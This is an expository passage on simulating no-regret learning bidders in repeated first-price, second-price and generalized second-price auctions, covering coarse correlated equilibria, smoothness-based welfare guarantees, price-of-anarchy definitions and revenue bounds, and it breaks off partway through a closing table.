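# Simulating learning bidders in repeated auctions to estimate revenue, welfare and the price of anarchy

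## Auctions, regret and the kinds of equilibrium

Researchers simulate learning bidders to study auctions that are too complicated to solve on paper. They write several bidding programs and run them against each other in the same auction thousands or millions of times. Each program adjusts its bids based on what its earlier bids earned, or what other bids would have earned. The researchers then compute the seller's revenue and check whether the items went to the bidders who valued them most. Much of this work concerns online advertising, where software already bids for advertisers and the same kind of auction runs repeatedly.

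The method relies on the fact that when programs learn well enough, their bids form, on average, a weaker kind of equilibrium than the one in most economics textbooks.

### Formats, welfare and revenue

A bidder's value is how much money winning is worth to it. Its profit is that value minus the price if it wins, and normally zero if it loses. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so with bids of 5 and 3 the winner pays 5. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder also wins but pays the highest losing bid, here 3.

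This small change in the payment rule alters how bidders should bid. In a second-price auction, a bidder's own bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so it can't do better than bidding its value. In a first-price auction, a bidder that bids its full value earns nothing even when it wins, so it bids less, which economists call bid shading. Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, work through the standard case of two bidders with independent values, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Suppose one bidder has value v and its rival bids half its own value. A bid of b, up to one half, then wins with probability 2b, and the expected profit 2b(v − b) is largest at b = v/2. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to bid half their values, so a bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.4. With n such bidders, the equilibrium bid is (n − 1)/n of the value,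 so the same bidder would bid 0.72 in an auction with ten bidders.

Search engines sell several advertising slots at once, mostly by the generalized second-price (GSP) auction. Advertisers bid an amount per click, the highest bidder gets the best slot, the second-highest gets the next, and so on. Each winner pays the next-highest bid for each click. If two slots attract 100 and 50 clicks and the bids are 10, 8 and 4, the top bidder pays 8 per click, or 800, and the second pays 4 per click, or 200. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction instead charges each winner the loss it causes the other bidders. Without the top bidder, the second would gain 50 clicks worth 8 each and the third would gain 50 clicks worth 4 each, so the top bidder pays 400 + 200 = 600. The second bidder displaces only the third and pays 200.

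Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2006) pointed out in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* that GSP resembles VCG but, unlike VCG, does not make honest bidding optimal. If the three bids above are the true values, the top bidder earns 100 × (10 − 8) = 200 under GSP. If it bid 7 instead, it would drop to the lower slot, pay 4 per click and earn 50 × (10 − 4) = 300.

Revenue is the total the bidders pay, which at these bids is 1,000 under GSP and 800 under VCG. Welfare is the total value the allocation creates, here 100 × 10 + 50 × 8 = 1,400. Payments only move money from bidders to seller, so welfare equals the bidders' profits plus revenue. The welfare ratio is the welfare achieved divided by the best possible welfare. If the top two bidders swapped slots, welfare would fall to 1,300 and the ratio to about 0.93.

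### Why equilibria are hard to derive

The tidy rule "bid half" depends on the two bidders being alike. Let one value be uniform between 0 and 1 and the other uniform between 0 and 2. William Vickrey found the equilibrium of this case in 1961, and the bids are already awkward:

$$s_1(v_1)=\frac{4}{3v_1}\left(1-\sqrt{1-\tfrac{3}{4}v_1^2}\right),\qquad s_2(v_2)=\frac{4}{3v_2}\left(\sqrt{1+\tfrac{3}{4}v_2^2}-1\right).$$

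The weaker bidder faces tougher competition and shades its bid less. With a value of 1 it bids 2/3, while a stronger rival with a value of 1.5 bids about 0.57 and loses. The item therefore sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less, though integrating over both distributions gives a welfare ratio of about 0.98. Vickrey also posed the problem for two uniform distributions with arbitrary endpoints, which stayed open for nearly 50 years, as Elzayn, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues (2021) note in *Equilibria in Auctions with Ad Types*. For most other pairs of distributions, the equilibrium solves a system of differential equations with no closed-form solution.

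Selling several slots complicates the equilibrium analysis. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) derives the Nash equilibrium of a first-price auction for two ad slots, but only for two bidders with known values and one pair of click rates. Kolumbus and Nisan believed this was the first such derivation. *Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2012) reports that GSP always has an efficient equilibrium when advertisers know each other's values, but may not have one when they don't.

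Equilibria of first-price auctions can be hard to compute. *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hollender and colleagues, 2024) studies auctions with finitely many values and bids, in which bidders may hold different beliefs about each other. It proves that deciding whether an equilibrium without randomised bids exists is NP-complete. An equilibrium with randomised bids always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete. Nobody knows a fast general algorithm for either kind of problem, and most computer scientists expect none exists. *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether an equilibrium without randomised bids exists is NP-hard even when all bidders share the same beliefs, provided their values may be correlated.

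Equilibria are easier to compute when all values are independent draws from one continuous distribution. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient algorithms for this case. The difficulty is intermediate when bidders' values are independent but come from different distributions. For continuous values and discrete bids, *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (2026) credits Chen and Peng with a hardness proof that needs an unusual tie-breaking rule, and with a polynomial-time approximation scheme for the usual rule, which splits ties evenly. The hardness results also concern the worst case, so a particular auction may be easy to solve, but they explain the appeal of a method that needs only the rules of the auction and a learning rule.

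### Regret

Regret is how much more a bidder would have earned per round by making the best single fixed bid throughout, with everyone else's bids unchanged. Write $u_i$ for bidder i's profit, $\mathbf b^t$ for all the bids in round t and $\mathbf b_{-i}^t$ for the bids of the others. After T rounds,

$$\text{Regret}_i=\max_{b}\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(b,\mathbf b_{-i}^t)\;-\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(\mathbf b^t).$$

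The regret calculation holds rivals' bids fixed, although real rivals would probably have reacted to a different bid. It compares the bidder's results with those of the best single bid for the whole history, which is an easier standard to meet than the best bid in each round.

A no-regret algorithm is a learning rule whose average regret goes to zero whatever the others do. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that such a rule must randomise, because an adversary who can predict its next choice can make that choice worthless and every alternative valuable in every round. Many simple randomised rules achieve no regret, including exponential weights, which makes each bid more likely the more it would have earned so far.

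Kolumbus and Nisan give an example small enough to check by hand. Two bidders each value an item at 1 in a first-price auction, and ties are split evenly. Their bids are always one of four pairs, (0, 0), (0.46, 0.46), (0.64, 0.64) and (0.73, 0.73), each in a quarter of the rounds. Every round is a tie, so each bidder wins half the time, and its average profit is

$$\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12\,(1+0.54+0.36+0.27)\approx 0.271.$$

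If one bidder switches to a fixed bid while the rival bids as before, the only fixed bids worth checking are those just above one of the rival's four bids.

| Fixed bid just above | Share of rounds won | Profit per win | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.46 | 1/2 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 0.64 | 3/4 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 0.73 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

No fixed bid would earn either bidder an average of 0.271 per round, so each bidder's regret is slightly negative. A bidder who always bid high would win every round but overpay when the rival bids little. The seller collects only (0 + 0.46 + 0.64 + 0.73)/4 ≈ 0.46 per round for an item that both bidders value at 1.

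### Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

Suppose a mediator draws a bid for every bidder from a joint distribution D and privately tells each bidder what to bid. The kinds of equilibrium differ in what a bidder may do instead of obeying.

- **Coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE):** no bidder gains by ignoring the mediator and committing in advance to one fixed bid b′. Formally, $\mathbb E_D[u_i(\mathbf b)]\ge \mathbb E_D[u_i(b',\mathbf b_{-i})]$ for every bidder i and every b′.
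- **Correlated equilibrium:** no bidder gains even by hearing its recommendation first and then changing it by some rule f. The condition becomes $\mathbb E_D[u_i(\mathbf b)]\ge \mathbb E_D[u_i(f(b_i),\mathbf b_{-i})]$ for every f.
- **Nash equilibrium:** the same condition holds and the bids are also independent of each other, so a bidder's recommendation carries no news about its rivals.

A fixed bid is a rule f that ignores the recommendation, so every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium. Hartline adds the partial converse that a CCE with independent bids is a Nash equilibrium.

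When D is the record of play, the CCE condition is the same as the regret formula, so the record is a CCE exactly when no bidder has regret. If each bidder's regret is at most ε, the record is an approximate CCE, in which no bidder can gain more than ε by switching to a fixed bid.

The four pairs are thus a CCE but not a correlated equilibrium. A bidder who is told to bid 0 can infer that the rival will bid 0 too, and by bidding 0.01 it earns 0.99 for certain instead of 0.5 on average. Adding a cent to the recommended bid also raises its profit at the other three pairs, and doing so every time raises its average profit from 0.271 to about 0.53. In Nash equilibrium, this incentive to outbid the rival pushes both bids up to 1, so both bidders earn nothing and the seller collects 1.

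This gap extends beyond the four-number example. Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016) proved in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* that when bidders know each other's values in a first-price auction, every correlated equilibrium produces the same winners and payments as some mixture of Nash equilibria without randomised bids. Revenue in a correlated equilibrium is therefore at least the second-highest value, whereas in a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) it can fall to about 26% of that value.

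### When values are random

So far each bidder's value has been fixed and known. If values vary, a strategy is a function from a bidder's own value to its bid. Each bidder knows its own value and the distribution of the others' values. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, each bidder's strategy maximises its expected profit for every value it might have, given the others' strategies. "Bid half your value" and Vickrey's two formulas are both Bayes-Nash equilibria.

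When values are random, the definition of a CCE must specify whether a deviating bidder may pick a separate fixed bid for each value or only one bid for all values. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) allows a bid per value, which suits bidders who track their regret separately at each value. "Bayesian CCE" has that meaning here. *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond* (Zhang, 2026) allows only a single bid and includes an example that shows how much the choice matters.

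In that example an item is worth 0 or 1 to both of two bidders, with equal probability. Both see the value and bid a third of it, and each earns 1/6 on average. A bidder who switched to a single fixed bid just above 1/3 would always win, but would pay for a worthless item half the time and earn just under 1/6. Neither bidder gains by switching to a fixed bid, so the single-bid condition holds. A bidder free to choose a bid for each value could nearly double its profit by still bidding 0 for the worthless item and bidding slightly above 1/3 for the valuable one, so the outcome fails the stricter condition.

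Every Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a Bayesian CCE, and every Bayesian CCE meets Zhang's looser condition. Correlated equilibrium has several competing Bayesian definitions, and not all of them fit into this chain. One is the Bayes correlated equilibrium. *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2024) points out that, in general, neither the set of these equilibria nor the set of Bayesian CCE contains the other.

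### Three quantities called the price of anarchy

The price of anarchy expresses how much welfare self-interested bidding can destroy. Researchers use the name for at least three different numbers.

Roughgarden and colleagues define two of them. The first is the lowest welfare ratio over all equilibria of a stated kind in one instance, meaning one auction format with particular values or a particular distribution of values. The second is the lowest such figure for a whole format over all instances, whatever the number of bidders and the distributions. Here, "price of anarchy of the instance" means the first, and "price of anarchy" alone means the second. The third number is the welfare ratio that one simulation reaches. Elzayn and colleagues call it the "empirical PoA" but concede that, strictly speaking, the price of anarchy is only the worst case. "Realised welfare ratio" is a safer name.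 In *Efficiency Guarantees from Data*, Hoy, Nekipelov and Syrgkanis (2015) introduce a related measure, a bound on inefficiency that they compute from observed bids instead of from the worst case.

Many papers also invert the ratio, dividing the best welfare by the achieved welfare. Caragiannis and colleagues give a bound of 1.282 for GSP with known values and no randomised bids. In the convention used here, where ratios are at most 1, that bound is 0.78, so at most 22% of the best welfare is lost.

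In the four-pair example, the item always goes to a bidder who values it at 1, so the realised welfare ratio is 1. The price of anarchy of the instance is also 1 for every kind of equilibrium. Over all single-item first-price auctions, the price of anarchy for CCE is about 0.63. None of these numbers reflects the seller's loss of more than half of the Nash revenue, so simulation studies need to measure revenue separately.

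If a run's record of play is a CCE, its realised ratio is at least the instance's price of anarchy for CCE, which is at least the price of anarchy for the auction format. If such a run ends with a ratio of 0.95, the worst CCE of that instance has a ratio of at most 0.95, but the run does not show how far below 0.95 it might be.

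## What theory guarantees about average play

In many auctions, low regret guarantees a minimum level of average welfare, whatever learning rules the bidders use. The proof first shows that when bidders have low regret, their average play is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). It then uses the auction's rules to limit how inefficient any such equilibrium can be, without having to solve for one.

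### From low regret to an approximate equilibrium

Let D be the joint distribution of all bidders' bids in a round picked at random from the T rounds of a run, so that a bidder's expected profit under D is its average profit over the run. If every bidder's average regret is at most ε, no bidder could raise its expected profit under D by more than ε by switching to a fixed bid. D is therefore an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE).

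The proof does not depend on how the bidders chose their bids, so they may even randomise independently in every round. Tardos points out in *Learning outcome in repeated games* that their bids still become correlated over the whole record, because all the bidders react to the same history. Avrim Blum and co-authors proved the limiting version in 2008, showing that the record of play approaches the set of CCE as no-regret bidders keep playing. The record may drift among several members of that set instead of converging to one.

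The result applies to the average over rounds, and the bids themselves may never settle. Suppose the two bidders from the earlier example cycle forever through their four pairs of bids, from (0, 0) up to (0.73, 0.73). Neither has any regret after a full cycle, but revenue in the latest round can range from 0 to 0.73. If both always bid the average, about 0.46, that would not be an equilibrium, because each would gain by bidding slightly more. Only the whole distribution of bids meets the CCE condition. Tardos plots a week of real bids from Bing's advertising auctions, and they never settle either.

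### The smoothness inequality

A CCE could in principle be very inefficient. Theorists rule this out using a property of the auction's rules called smoothness. Tim Roughgarden introduced it for general games in 2009 and observed that the smoothness inequality that bounds welfare in Nash equilibria also bounds it in every CCE. Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, adapted the idea to auctions by including a separate term for the seller's revenue in the inequality.

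Fix the bidders' values, and write OPT for the best possible welfare and Rev(**b**) for the revenue at bids **b**. An auction is (λ, μ)-smooth if every bidder i has an alternative bid $b_i^*$, possibly random, such that for all possible bids **b**

$$\sum_i u_i(b_i^*,\mathbf b_{-i})\;\ge\;\lambda\,\mathrm{OPT}-\mu\,\mathrm{Rev}(\mathbf b).$$

In each term on the left, one bidder switches to an alternative bid while the others keep theirs. The alternative may depend on the bidders' values but not on their current bids, because regret is measured against a bid fixed in advance. Syrgkanis and Tardos also study a version in which the alternative may depend on the bidder's own current bid. That version helps with auctions held in sequence, but its guarantee covers only correlated equilibria, not every CCE.

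A first-price auction is smooth with λ = 1/2 and μ = 1, which follows from what each bidder would earn by switching to a bid of half its value. Let v be the highest value and p the highest bid in **b**, which is also the revenue. If the bidder with value v switches to v/2, it either wins and earns v/2, or loses and earns zero because a rival bid at least v/2. In the second case p is at least v/2, so v/2 − p is at most zero. The bidder's profit is therefore at least v/2 − p in both cases. The other bidders cannot lose money by bidding half their values, so the profits add up to at least ½ OPT − Rev.

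Now let n bidders play T rounds with average regret of at most ε each. Every bidder's average profit is at least what its alternative bid would have earned, minus ε. Adding these up and applying the smoothness inequality in every round gives, with bars for averages over rounds,

$$\sum_i \bar u_i\;\ge\;\lambda\,\mathrm{OPT}-\mu\,\overline{\mathrm{Rev}}-n\varepsilon .$$

When μ = 1, adding average revenue to both sides turns profits into welfare, cancels the revenue term and leaves

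$$\overline{\mathrm{Welfare}}\;\ge\;\lambda\,\mathrm{OPT}-n\varepsilon .$$

Bidders without regret in a first-price auction thus achieve at least half the best possible welfare on average. The guarantee requires only that they do at least as well as if they had bid half their values, even if they never actually bid that way. If μ is greater than 1, a similar argument guarantees a fraction λ/μ of the best possible welfare.

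Syrgkanis and Tardos obtain a better guarantee from a random alternative. The bidder with the highest value v draws its bid x from the density 1/(v − x) on the range from 0 to (1 − 1/e)v, and the others bid 0. If the highest rival bid is q, and q lies within that range, the expected profit is

$$\int_q^{(1-1/e)v}(v-x)\cdot\frac{1}{v-x}\,dx=\Bigl(1-\frac1e\Bigr)v-q .$$

A higher bid earns less when it wins, and the density rises just fast enough to offset this. If q lies above the range, the bidder earns zero, which is still more than the right-hand side. Since q is at most p, the auction is smooth with λ = 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, and μ = 1. A bidder with no regret against any fixed bid also has no regret against a random mixture of fixed bids, so the rest of the argument still holds. For Bayes-Nash equilibria with independent values, *First Price Auction is $1-1/e^2$ Efficient* (2022) improves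 the guarantee to about 0.865.

The regret term can lower these guarantees substantially. With ten bidders, a best welfare of 1 and an average regret of 0.01 each, the guarantee falls from 0.63 to 0.53. For a single item with fixed values, however, the factor n is unnecessary if no bidder bids above its own value. The other bidders' profits then cannot be negative, so only the regret of the highest-value bidder matters, and the guarantee is 0.62.

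Other formats have their own values of λ and μ. In an all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids, the highest-value bidder can draw a bid uniformly between 0 and v. It wins with probability at least 1 − p/v and pays v/2 on average, so its average earnings are at least v/2 − p, which gives a guarantee of 1/2. Syrgkanis and Tardos also proved a guarantee of 1/2 for first-price auctions of ad slots, and *Robust Analysis of Auction Equilibria* (Hartline, Hoy and Taggart, 2023) raises it to 0.63.

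Syrgkanis and Tardos prove that when several smooth auctions run at once, the combined auction is also smooth, with the same λ and μ as its parts, provided that the items are not complements, such as a left and a right shoe. Roughgarden and colleagues report that with complements, simultaneous first-price auctions can have equilibria that achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare. They also report that the number of possible bid combinations grows exponentially with the number of items, and that under standard complexity assumptions no fast algorithm can always guarantee no regret. A simulation of many simultaneous auctions may therefore never reach the low regret that the guarantee requires.

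### Second-price payments and semi-smoothness

The second-price auction is not smooth. Suppose one bidder values the item at 1 but bids 0, while another values it at 0.01 and bids 1. The low-value bidder wins and pays nothing. The high-value bidder would have to pay 1 to win, so neither bidder has any regret, but the welfare ratio is 0.01. Revenue is 0, so it does not reflect the winning bid that keeps the high-value bidder out.

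Roughgarden and colleagues describe the remedy, which is to replace revenue in the inequality with the winning bids and assume that nobody bids above its value. The winning bids then add up to at most the welfare, and the guarantee becomes λ/(1 + μ). In a single-item second-price auction, using one's true value as the alternative bid gives λ = μ = 1 and a guarantee of 1/2. The assumption is easier to defend in GSP, where a bidder never gains by bidding above its value, than in simultaneous second-price auctions, where it sometimes can.

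For GSP the half-value bid works again. Suppose bidder i, with value $v_i$ per click, would get slot k in the best allocation, and let it switch to $v_i/2$. If it lands in slot k or a better one, it pays at most half its value per click, so it earns at least half of what slot k is worth to it. If it lands lower, at least k rivals bid $v_i/2$ or more, so the bid that held slot k before the switch was at least $v_i/2$. Write B(**b**) for the sum of the winning bids, each multiplied by the clicks of its slot. Adding up over the bidders gives

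$$\sum_i u_i(v_i/2,\mathbf b_{-i})\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\mathrm{OPT}-B(\mathbf b).$$

The guarantee is therefore 1/4. Replacing the half-value bid with the random bid from the first-price proof raises it to (1 − 1/e)/2, about 0.32, and more careful arguments give a higher bound.

Slot k appears in this proof, but bidder i can work out the alternative bid from its own value alone, without knowing which slot k is. Brendan Lucier and Renato Paes Leme named this stronger property semi-smoothness in 2011, and the half-value bid in a first-price auction has it too. Ordinary smoothness allows the alternative to depend on everyone's values. In simultaneous auctions of different items, for example, each bidder's alternative is to bid half its value on the item it would receive in the best allocation, and it needs to know its rivals' values to identify that item.

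GSP needs the stronger property because advertisers' values may be correlated, for instance when they all bid for the same user's attention. Roughgarden and colleagues explain that a semi-smooth auction keeps its guarantee however the values are correlated, even if bidders receive signals about each other's values. An auction that is only smooth can lose almost all its welfare when values are correlated.

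### When values change from round to round

*No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* extends the theory from bidders whose values stay fixed throughout the run to bidders whose values change at random, by treating each possible value as a separate learner. Two bidders with ten possible values each become two populations of ten learners. In every round, all twenty learners choose a bid, but only one drawn at random from each population plays the auction, and the other eighteen earn nothing.

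Each learner's value is fixed, so the twenty learners play an ordinary game whose rules include a random draw. A learner has no regret if no single fixed bid would have earned it more. If no learner has regret, then none of the original bidders could have earned more by fixing one bid for each value, which is the condition for a Bayesian coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE).

A strategy here lists what a bidder would bid at each of its possible values. Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos assume that each bidder has finitely many possible values, drawn independently across bidders and rounds. They prove that the joint distribution of all bidders' strategies and values over the rounds so far converges, with probability 1, to a set of distributions. In every distribution in this set, the strategies form a Bayesian CCE and are independent of the values drawn in the same round. The strategies themselves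 may keep changing forever, as bids may when values are fixed.

Independence between bidders' values allows the welfare guarantee to carry over to any smooth auction. A bidder who does not know its rivals' values cannot compute an alternative bid that depends on them, so in the proof it draws imaginary values for its rivals from the known distribution and uses the alternative bid that would suit those values. The imaginary and real values have the same distribution, so the smoothness inequality holds on average with the same λ and μ. If μ = 1, average welfare is then eventually at least λ times the expected best welfare.

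The theorem's bound on how long this takes is far too large to be useful. Let |Σ| be the number of possible combinations of strategies, |V| the number of combinations of values, and H the largest value. With probability 1 − ρ, average welfare falls short of the guarantee by no more than δ, apart from the regret term, once the number of rounds reaches

$$\frac{54\,n^3\,|\Sigma|\,|V|^2H^3}{\delta^3}\,\ln\frac{2}{\rho}.$$

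For two bidders with ten possible values and ten possible bids, |Σ| is 10²⁰. With H = 1, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the formula gives more than 10³⁰ rounds.

Semi-smooth auctions avoid this problem because each bidder's alternative bid depends only on its own value, so the inequality applies directly to the values drawn in each round. If no bidder could have gained more than ε per round by using one fixed bid for each value, average welfare in a first-price auction is at least 0.63 times the average best possible welfare, minus nε. This holds for a run of any length, so a researcher can measure regret at the end of a simulation and compute the guarantee for that run without a convergence theorem.

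Both arguments require the bidders to stay the same. If new bidders with different values keep replacing old ones, the best fixed bid for the whole history may be a poor choice in every period. Tardos describes work with Thodoris Lykouris and Vasilis Syrgkanis on learners that give extra weight to recent rounds. With these learners, welfare in many large smooth games stays close to the usual guarantee even if each of n players has about a 1/log n chance of being replaced in any round. Both arguments also require that nothing, such as a shrinking budget, carries over from one auction to the next.

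### Why revenue is harder to guarantee

The welfare proof works because the revenue term cancels. The smoothness inequality implies that the bidders' profits and the seller's revenue cannot both be low, so welfare is substantial, but it does not determine how bidders and seller share that welfare. For example, in a second-price auction with values of 1 and 0.9 and respective bids of 1 and 0, neither bidder has any regret and welfare is at its maximum, yet the seller earns nothing.

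Revenue guarantees therefore need further conditions, and often a reserve price, which is the lowest bid the seller will accept. *Price of Anarchy for Auction Revenue* (2014) proved the central result for first-price auctions, and Hartline and colleagues later gave a more general version. Revenue is at least (1 − 1/e)/2, or about 32%, of what the best possible auction would earn, under four conditions:

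- The bidders' values are independent, and each distribution is regular. If F is the distribution function of a bidder's value and f its density, regularity means that the "virtual value" v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) never falls as v rises.
- Each bidder faces its own monopoly reserve, the price a seller would set if that bidder were the only customer. For a value uniform between 0 and 1 it is 1/2.
- A bidder bids at least its reserve exactly when its value is at least the reserve.
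- Once a bidder's own value is known, its bid reveals nothing more about the others' values.

The proof uses Roger Myerson's 1981 result that expected revenue equals the winner's expected virtual value. Hartline and colleagues repeat the welfare argument with virtual values in place of values. The sum of profits and revenue then becomes the winner's expected virtual value plus revenue. Since the expected virtual value equals revenue, twice the revenue is at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum.

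The Bayesian CCE that learners approach satisfy the fourth condition, so the result applies to learning bidders as well as to Bayes-Nash equilibria. Low regret does not imply the third condition. For example, a bidder with value 0.6 who always loses to a bid of 0.9 has no regret whether it bids above or below a reserve of 0.5. Applying the guarantee to a simulation therefore requires checking the third condition separately.

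Hartline and colleagues describe their revenue bound as loose. *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction* (2022) reports a better bound of about 38%, which needs only a single reserve for all bidders. This bound follows from work on posted prices. If every bidder who can afford the reserve bids at least that much, the auction earns at least as much as a shop that offers the item at the same price.

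Without a reserve, the guaranteed revenue can be very small. Zhang calculates the lowest possible revenue of a first-price auction when the item has the same uncertain value to every bidder, whatever the bidders know about that value. The table shows the results for a value distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. In a Bayes correlated equilibrium, a bidder can adjust its bid to everything it knows, whereas the CCE column uses Zhang's looser, single-bid condition.

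| Bidders | Lowest revenue, Bayes correlated equilibrium | Lowest revenue, CCE |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.094 |
| 5 | 0.222 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 0.237 | 0.192 |
| 100 | 0.249 | 0.242 |

In the worst case for two bidders, both bid 0 whenever the value is below about 0.673, and one of them gets the item free. Above that value, they submit identical bids that rise with the value. Each earns (0.5 − 0.047)/2 ≈ 0.226 on average. A bidder who switched to a fixed bid just above 0 would win every low-value item outright, but would still average only 0.673²/2 ≈ 0.226. Higher fixed bids do no better, because they overpay for the low-value items.

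A reserve of about 0.148 raises the minimum revenue from 0.047 to 0.106, even though the item then goes unsold about 62% of the time. In a second-price auction without a reserve, the minimum revenue is zero for any number of bidders, because one bidder can bid the highest possible value while the others bid 0, and no bidder gains by changing their bid.

When bidders' values differ, Zhang proves a lower bound on revenue but does not establish whether any CCE reaches it. For two bidders with independent values uniform between 0 and 1, solving Zhang's equation gives a bound of about 0.018, compared with revenue of 1/3 in the Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Zhang notes that the minimum can be higher for algorithms that use information about the value, such as learners that track regret separately at each value.

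## How much outcomes without regret can differ

Two runs of the same auction can both end with no regret for any bidder and still give the seller very different revenue. In a first-price auction between two bidders who both value the item at 1, average revenue can range from 0.26 to 1. The range is narrower when there are more bidders, or when bidders have no regret against a richer set of alternatives than fixed bids. When values are random, the range also depends on whether low values are more common than high ones.

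### Revenue when values are known

Feldman and colleagues construct the coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) at the low end of that range. In every round both bidders make the same random bid, and each wins half the time. The bid is never above 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63, and the probability that it is at most b is

$$F(b)=\frac{1}{e\,(1-b)}.$$

Since F(0) = 1/e, both bid 0 in about 37% of rounds. The average price is the integral of the probability that the bid exceeds b:

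$$\int_0^{1-1/e}\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{e(1-b)}\Bigr)db=\Bigl(1-\frac1e\Bigr)-\frac1e=1-\frac2e\approx 0.264.$$

The bidders share the remaining 2/e, so each earns 1/e ≈ 0.368 per round. A bidder who switched to a fixed bid b between 0 and 0.63 would win with probability F(b) and earn 1 − b per win, for an average of (1 − b)F(b) = 1/e per round. This is what the bidder already earns, and higher bids earn less. The earlier example with four pairs of bids approximates this distribution.

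No CCE of this auction gives the seller less than 1 − 2/e on average. Let α be the average of the two bidders' profits, so that the average price is 1 − 2α. At least one bidder earns no more than α. In a CCE, that bidder could not earn more by always bidding a fixed amount x, so the probability that the price is x or less is at most α/(1 − x). This limit implies that the average price is at least 1 − α + α ln α. Since the average price is also 1 − 2α, α must be at most 1/e, and the average price is therefore at least 1 − 2/e.

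Feldman and colleagues extend the bound to any number of bidders with any known values. Revenue in a CCE is always at least 26% of the second-highest value, even if bidders bid above their own values. When n bidders all have the same value, the minimum is 1 − n/eⁿ⁻¹ of that value, which rises quickly from 59% for three bidders to 80% for four and 91% for five. Revenue also approaches the second-highest value when the highest value is far above it. The worst losses therefore occur with few bidders whose values are close together.

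When the item has the same uncertain value to everyone, the gap between the lowest revenue in a CCE and in a Bayes correlated equilibrium shrinks more slowly as bidders are added. Zhang proves that it shrinks in proportion to log N/N for N bidders. The proof also shows why the worst cases for revenue have identical bids. Zhang takes any CCE and replaces each round's bids with one common bid, no higher than the old winning bid. This preserves the joint distribution of the item's value and the highest rival bid that a randomly chosen bidder faces, so any fixed bid earns the same as before on average. The bidders together profit at least as much as before because the price is no higher. No bidder gains a reason to deviate, and the seller earns no more than before.

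### Regret against swaps

These low prices disappear if bidders also have no regret against rules such as "bid 0.01 whenever you would have bid 0", which swap one of a bidder's bids for another and leave its other bids unchanged. A bidder's swap regret is the most it could have gained from any set of these swaps. When no bidder has swap regret, the record of play is a correlated equilibrium.

The reason is in Feldman and colleagues' proof that the seller always receives at least the second-highest value in such an equilibrium. Suppose the price were sometimes lower, and consider the rounds with prices close to the lowest one that occurs. One of the two highest-value bidders wins at most half of these rounds. By slightly raising only its bids in these rounds, this bidder would win all of them and pay hardly more per win. A fixed bid cannot achieve this, because it also replaces the bidder's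 bids in every other round.

A finite run leaves some swap regret, which weakens the guarantee. Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions*, measure by how much. In their model, values lie between 0 and 1, bids are multiples of 1/k and nobody overbids. If no bidder could gain more than ε per round from swaps, average revenue is at least

$$v_2-\frac3k-C\,\varepsilon k^2,$$

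where v₂ is the second-highest value and C a constant. Extending earlier proofs to approximate equilibria gave an error term that grew faster than any power of k.

With the best general guarantee on swap regret, revenue comes within 3/k + δ of v₂ after roughly k⁵/δ² rounds, where δ is a small error. For k = 20 and δ = 0.1, that is 320 million rounds, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, and the 3/k term alone still allows a shortfall of 0.15. Revenue rose faster than this bound requires in Ipsen and Skoulakis's experiments. Exponential weights guarantees only that regret against fixed bids vanishes, which doesn't rule out the 26% case. The outcome an algorithm reaches depends on the details of its learning rule.

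### Welfare bounds for first-price auctions

Welfare can also fall when known values differ. The distribution F from the revenue example gives the worst case. Suppose Alice values the item at 1 and Bob values it at 0. In each round, both make the same bid, drawn at random from F. Bob receives the item when both bid 0, and Alice wins every other tie. Alice wins a share 1 − 1/e of the rounds and pays 1 − 2/e per round on average, so she earns 1/e, and again no fixed bid would earn her more. Bob earns nothing and cannot do better. The welfare ratio is 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63, which equals the guarantee that follows from smoothness.

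Bob often bids far above his value, which is odd, and he avoids a loss only because Alice wins those ties. Feldman and colleagues therefore also study bidders who never overbid. If Bob's value is v, Alice can then secure a profit of almost 1 − v by always bidding just above v. This raises the lowest possible welfare ratio to 0.81. In the worst case Bob's value is about 0.73, and their formulas imply that he wins 68% of the rounds. Banning overbidding does not improve the revenue bound, because neither bidder overbids in the 26% case.

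The table lists these bounds beside earlier ones for Bayes-Nash equilibria with random values. Roughgarden and colleagues cover correlated values, and *First Price Auction is $1-1/e^2$ Efficient*, by Yaonan Jin and Pinyan Lu, covers independent values. Jin and Lu's guarantee is the highest possible for independent values.

| Bidders' values | Kind of equilibrium | Guaranteed welfare ratio | Guaranteed revenue, as a share of the second-highest value |
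|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Nash or correlated | 1 | 1 |
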